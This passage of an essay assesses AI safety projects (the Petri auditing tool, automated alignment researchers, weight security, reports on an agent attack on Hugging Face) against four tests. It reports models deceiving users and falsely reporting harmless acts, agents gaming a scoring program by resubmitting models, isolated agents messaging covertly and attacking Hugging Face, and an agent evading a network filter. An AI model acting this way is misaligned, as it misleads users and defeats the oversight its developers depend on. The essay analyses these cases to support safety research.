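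Participants gave Michael and Michelle similar credit for the same qualities. The bias appeared when they rated how much each quality mattered to the job. They considered education more important when Michael had it than when he didn't, but they didn't do the same for Michelle. In another experiment, about a professor of women's studies, the bias favoured women. When Uhlmann and Cohen had some participants commit to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared. They also found that people who thought of themselves as objective tended to show more bias.

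A researcher at a lab has the same freedom to adjust the standard. They can judge an in-house project by whether its safeguard works on the most capable model, and a public paper that nobody has used by whether it gives the whole field something to build on. Both standards are reasonable, but nearly every project will pass if the researcher chooses between them after seeing it.

The participants in these experiments had nothing at stake and had never met the applicants, whereas a researcher usually knows the project before anyone mentions criteria. A team can partly avoid this problem by agreeing on criteria for every project it will start in the next six months, before anyone has proposed one. The criteria may still be bad, but agreeing on them early stops people from changing them to suit a project.

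For the four projects below, the criteria are:

- **Rival test:** pass if one would welcome the project from any frontier developer, or would object only because of a fact that outsiders can check.
- **Lost-race test:** pass if people outside the lab could keep using the main result after the lab stopped work.
- **Publication test:** pass if other developers can already get the full method. A good reason for secrecy goes on the record but doesn't turn a fail into a pass.
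- **Lead test:** pass if most of the value would remain even if the project changed nobody's chance of leading.

### Writing down what would change the answer

In *What just happened?*, Ngo proposes that people state the cruxes of their more complicated decisions, meaning the beliefs that should make them reconsider if they stop holding them. If events disprove a crux, the person should admit it and say publicly if the decision now rests on something else. Ngo prefers individuals to do this in their own names, because group statements tend to leave nobody accountable.

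For the agent project, a researcher might write, "I call this work useful to other labs because I expect us to publish the training method by the end of March. If we don't, I'll describe it as work on our own products." In April, anyone can check whether the method was published. A statement like "We intend to share our insights when appropriate" can't be checked this way because it doesn't specify what will be shared or when.

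Ngo's own crux is that research is robustly valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and people of high integrity do it. He hopes readers will have some reason to trust him if they see him stick to this standard or explain why he changed it. Cruxes about a release, a number or a deadline work better, because two people could argue for years about whether a third has integrity.

When a crux involves confidential plans, the researcher can give a dated copy of the answer to a colleague on another team, who keeps it until the review. This is weaker than a public statement, but it still prevents the researcher from quietly rewriting the answer.

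### A second opinion and a review date

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside experts who verify developers' safety claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. A single project needs much less. The researcher can send the anonymous description from the rival test and the list of outputs from the lost-race test to someone at a university or non-profit. That person answers all four questions before seeing the researcher's answers. Where the two disagree, they look for the fact that explains it.

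The outsider shouldn't be hoping for a job at the lab or have built a reputation on attacking it. They also need to see enough of the project to judge it. If the lab won't allow this, the record should show that only an insider has assessed the project.

The review date should fall soon after the earliest crux is due to be resolved. For most projects that means within a year, because a prediction about which lab will adopt a method is useless if nobody checks it before the method is obsolete.

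The verdicts below rely on public documents, and people inside the labs may know facts that would change them.

### Petri, an open auditing tool

Petri is Anthropic's tool for finding bad behaviour in AI models. A researcher gives an "auditor" model a short instruction in plain English. In one example, the auditor must pose as a partner at a wealth management firm and let the model under test discover that, from tomorrow, new instructions will make it push every client towards risky investments. The auditor invents the files, tools and messages the scenario needs and talks with the model. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other faults.

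For the launch described in *Petri* (2025), Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 models from several developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates Anthropic found concerning. Some models, acting as agents inside imaginary companies, also tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as putting sugar in candy.

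Anthropic released Petri's code, instructions and scoring guide for the judge. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 instructions and tried to stop models from noticing that they were being tested, since a model that notices may behave better than usual. More realistic scenarios and a filter for implausible ones together cut the rate at which Claude models noticed by a median of 47%. Anthropic gave the project to an independent non-profit in May 2026, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026).

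Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that Britain's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of testing whether models would sabotage safety research. The institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found no sabotage by three Claude models and GPT-5, though it warns that a model might misbehave only when it is confident it won't be caught. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind runs Petri on its own models before release.

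Petri passes the rival test. Suppose OpenAI had published the same tool, with scenarios written at OpenAI and a results table that put a GPT model joint first. An Anthropic researcher would probably welcome it but ask who had chosen the scenarios and who had done the judging. Outsiders can ask the same about Petri. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family, so it averaged the results over five auditors and five judges from three companies. Giving Petri to a non-profit further reduces the concern.

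Petri passes the other tests too. Meridian Labs could keep developing it if Anthropic closed, and users can choose another company's model as the auditor. Anyone can download the full tool. It would be just as useful if Anthropic weren't ahead. As with the agent project's trial tasks, developers could train on the public scenarios, so auditors need to keep writing new ones.

Passing these tests shows who can benefit from Petri but little about how well it works. Anthropic cautions that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because they depend on the choice of scenarios, and recommends comparing models instead. A company that cites a good Petri score as proof of safety is therefore claiming more than Petri's makers do. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) ran a series of checks on version 2.0 using small models and found that only some of its scoring categories passed. *Audit tools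 of the trade* (2026) adds that an auditor's findings can depend on the background material it receives.

A sensible crux for Petri is that other frontier developers will run it and act on the results. If none of them has published Petri results for its own new model by the end of 2027, the estimate of Petri's value to other labs should come down, but every verdict would stay the same.

### Automated alignment researchers

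Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten common failures, including deception, flattery and obeying jailbreaks. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic, one of them on its fellowship programme.

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

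The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the new training closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to close as large a share of this gap as possible on three to five benchmarks, and their score was the geometric mean of the shares (the nth root of the product of n shares). Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 give about 0.29, and a single zero makes the score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on one benchmark and neglecting the others. The scoring program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

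For all ten failures, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose ideas for seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this contest was less fair than it sounds. The humans got one attempt, with no revisions, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. The agents also broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

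In another trial, closer to real products, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Trained on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the early version's score on that audit, which covered only the ten failures, so the gap between the two models may be larger in ordinary use.

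Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks. Running an agent costs about $4 an hour in fees, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost a little under $1,000, plus the cost of computing for training and scoring. They report trying the approach on only one production-grade model, Anthropic's own, and it is too early to know whether other developers will adopt it.

The project passes every test:

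- An Anthropic researcher should be just as pleased to see OpenAI publish such a study.
- If Anthropic shut down, others would still have the code. It has worked on models from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta and Google, and another company's agent could probably take Claude's place.
- Other developers can get the full method for open models, though nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the trial on the early version of Claude.
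- No step in the argument for it requires Anthropic to lead.

Despite that record, the work could make AI more dangerous by speeding up the whole field. Most of the system would run just as well with coding benchmarks in place of the deception ones. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that making models better at alignment research is extremely similar to making them better at capabilities research. He finds it easy to imagine that if labs had tried to automate alignment a few years earlier, they would have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He says the usual defence is that the work could matter in a future where the two skills diverge. Karnofsky's hopeful scenario also needs something like this work, because in it AI does a great deal of safety research in a few months.

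Chen and colleagues note that serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing a fix for them will be slow. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback comes more easily. If so, a better automated researcher will help the capabilities team more than the safety team.

The published system may not add much to that danger, since setting agents to compete on a benchmark is an obvious idea and product teams already have good reason to try it. But in Gan's scenario, each week of acceleration adds about half a percentage point of risk. At that rate, if the methods raised every lab's chance of a good outcome by one point, speeding up the field by two weeks would cancel the benefit.

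The four tests miss this effect on pace, as they did with human feedback. A researcher can supplement them by asking what a rival's product team would build first after reading the paper. If capabilities teams are the paper's main users a year later, the researcher should stop counting the project as safety work, regardless of its original purpose.

### Protecting one lab's model weights

Weight security does badly on the tests but is probably still worth doing. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards.

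Anthropic described its new defences in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They included more than 100 security controls, among them a requirement for a second person to authorise access to the model's weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because weights are so large, these limits slow down theft and give staff time to notice. Copying a one-terabyte model at one megabyte per second, for example, would take more than 11 days. Anthropic designed the controls to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups, and didn't claim that they would stop the most capable governments. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the controls work, because a year without a theft could also mean that nobody tried to steal the weights.

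*What AI companies should do*, a commentator's list of recommendations, says that before AI can greatly speed up AI research, labs should be able to switch on security that could withstand the best-resourced states, with about three months' notice. It suggests upper limits of $10 billion to install this security, another $10 billion a year and a 75% slowdown in research. These are rough guesses, but a company that came anywhere near those limits would be accepting an enormous safety tax.

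Weight security passes the rival test easily. A stolen OpenAI model could do as much harm as a stolen Claude, so people at Anthropic should be glad to hear that OpenAI has locked its weights away. It fails the other three:

- If the lab falls far behind, few thieves will want its weights, and the locks on its servers don't protect the winner's.
- The lab can't publish the full details of its defences without helping the people it wants to keep out.
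- Nearly all the gain in the formula comes from changing who is likely to lead.

The three labs in the worked example, whose average chance of a good outcome was 0.50, show why the last failure is misleading. If a thief who copied lab A's weights had a 0.05 chance of building the decisive systems, taken proportionally from all three labs, and a 0.2 chance of handling them well, a theft would lower the overall chance of a good outcome to 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.485, a loss of 0.015. Better security that cut the chance of a theft from 40% to 20% would therefore raise the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.2 × 0.015 = 0.003.

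All of that is positional value, so the lead test removes it. But the calculation doesn't depend on A being safer than B or C. Security helps as long as the thief would be less careful than the labs are on average, and it would be worth the same 0.003 if the thief had targeted B. The test removes the value of keeping out a reckless newcomer along with the value of taking customers from a careful competitor.

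*What AI companies should do* predicts several harms from theft, which can be sorted in a similar way. Theft enables misuse and conflict between states, and it undermines any agreement that depends on few groups having the technology. Those would be problems even if no lab were ahead. Theft would also make it harder for American labs to gain a large lead, or to slow down on their own while keeping one. Only someone counting on American labs to do one of those two things needs to defend the leading lab.

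The failed publication test is also less worrying than it looks, because the obstacle to publishing is that attackers would use the details. Much of the general knowledge is already public. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) lists 38 ways of attacking a lab and sets out five levels of security that any developer could aim for.

A lab might still use the threat of theft as an excuse to keep its alignment methods secret. *What AI companies should do* focuses on extreme security for weights and code and doesn't recommend the same protection for research secrets, partly because staff who can hardly talk to outsiders may think less clearly. The risk of someone stealing a lab's model is a reason to secure its weights and code, but not to withhold an alignment paper.

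The benefit to the world depends on thieves being unable to get an equally powerful model elsewhere. If anyone could legally download one, guarding this lab's copy would do little for the world, although the lab would still want to guard its investment.

### Public reports on the Hugging Face incident

The reports on the break-in at Hugging Face are a simpler case, and publishing them probably hurt OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. METR published a *Brief independent investigation* into how the agents had behaved.

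METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers. Other developers who run many agents at once should check whether agents that are supposed to be separate really are, and they can do this without knowing how the agents broke in.

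The rival test can mislead here, because a competitor's staff might welcome OpenAI's report simply for embarrassing OpenAI. Swapping the names is more revealing. Someone at Anthropic who is glad that OpenAI published should want Anthropic to publish as much about its own incidents. Anthropic has published an account of three of them. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) cites that account alongside OpenAI's report and one from the AI Security Institute. For a similar incident at Meta, it cites a Reuters story relaying another outlet's reporting. So publishing incident reports has spread beyond one company, but perhaps not to all of them.

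The reports pass the remaining tests. Readers would keep the findings if OpenAI fell behind or stopped work, and the lessons apply whichever company leads. OpenAI had to be near the frontier to have agents capable of this, but it doesn't have to stay there for the findings to be useful. Delaying the release of technical details that would help someone repeat the attack doesn't keep the main lessons from other developers.

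Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the incident secret. OpenAI had more choice about how much to explain and whether to let METR investigate. That makes the report decent evidence of openness, though weaker than if OpenAI had revealed an incident nobody else knew about.

Publishing the lessons also didn't ensure that anyone applied them. The OpenAI agent that got past a network filter in September did so less than a month after the reports came out. A useful crux would be that other labs will change how they isolate agents because of the reports. At the review, the researcher could look for a developer that credits the reports with a specific change.

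### What to do after a failed test

If a project fails the publication test only because of commercial advantage, the obvious remedy is to publish more of it. *What AI companies should do* recommends that labs share safety research as a public good, so that powerful AI is safer even if somebody else builds it. When open publication would be unwise, it adds, sharing with other labs can sometimes keep most of the benefit with little downside. The team behind the agent project could start by publishing the training method, which it was withholding only to stop rivals from catching up.

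Some work fits only one company's systems, so publishing it would change little unless the researcher redesigns it. If the agent's training relies on confidential customer records, the team could write artificial tasks that produce a similar improvement and check that they work on another developer's model. A lab working on weight security could turn what it has learned into a standard or an inspection that other labs can use, without revealing its own settings. This takes time away from the lab's product, so managers should decide at the start whether to set aside that time.

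The remaining option is to defend the work openly as competitive. The researcher writes, "This project mainly helps our company to lead," and argues that the conditions for backing one firm hold. The lab should then pay for the project from its product budget and leave it out of its public figures for safety spending. Some researchers will find it hard to write that statement about their project, which may be a reason to choose another. Weight security needs a different defence because its value comes from keeping dangerous systems away from thieves. Its supporters should say so and explain why the failed tests don't count against it.

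A project that passes may also need changes if it could speed up the field. The team behind an automated researcher could release the training methods that reduced deception and the benchmarks that measured it, but share the system that found them only with safety groups for the first year. This restriction would make the project fail the publication test under the strict criterion above, but it might also make the project safer.

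| Project | Rival test | Lost-race test | Publication test | Lead test | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Useful to every lab, if they run it and act on the results |
| Automated alignment researchers | Pass | Pass | Pass, except for the trial on Claude | Pass | Possible false pass: may speed up capabilities everywhere |
| Weight security at one lab | Pass | Fail | Fail, for a good reason | Fail | False failure: worth doing because it keeps out reckless newcomers |
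| Reports on the Hugging Face incident | Pass | Pass | Pass, with some details delayed | Pass | Useful to every lab, if they change how they isolate agents |
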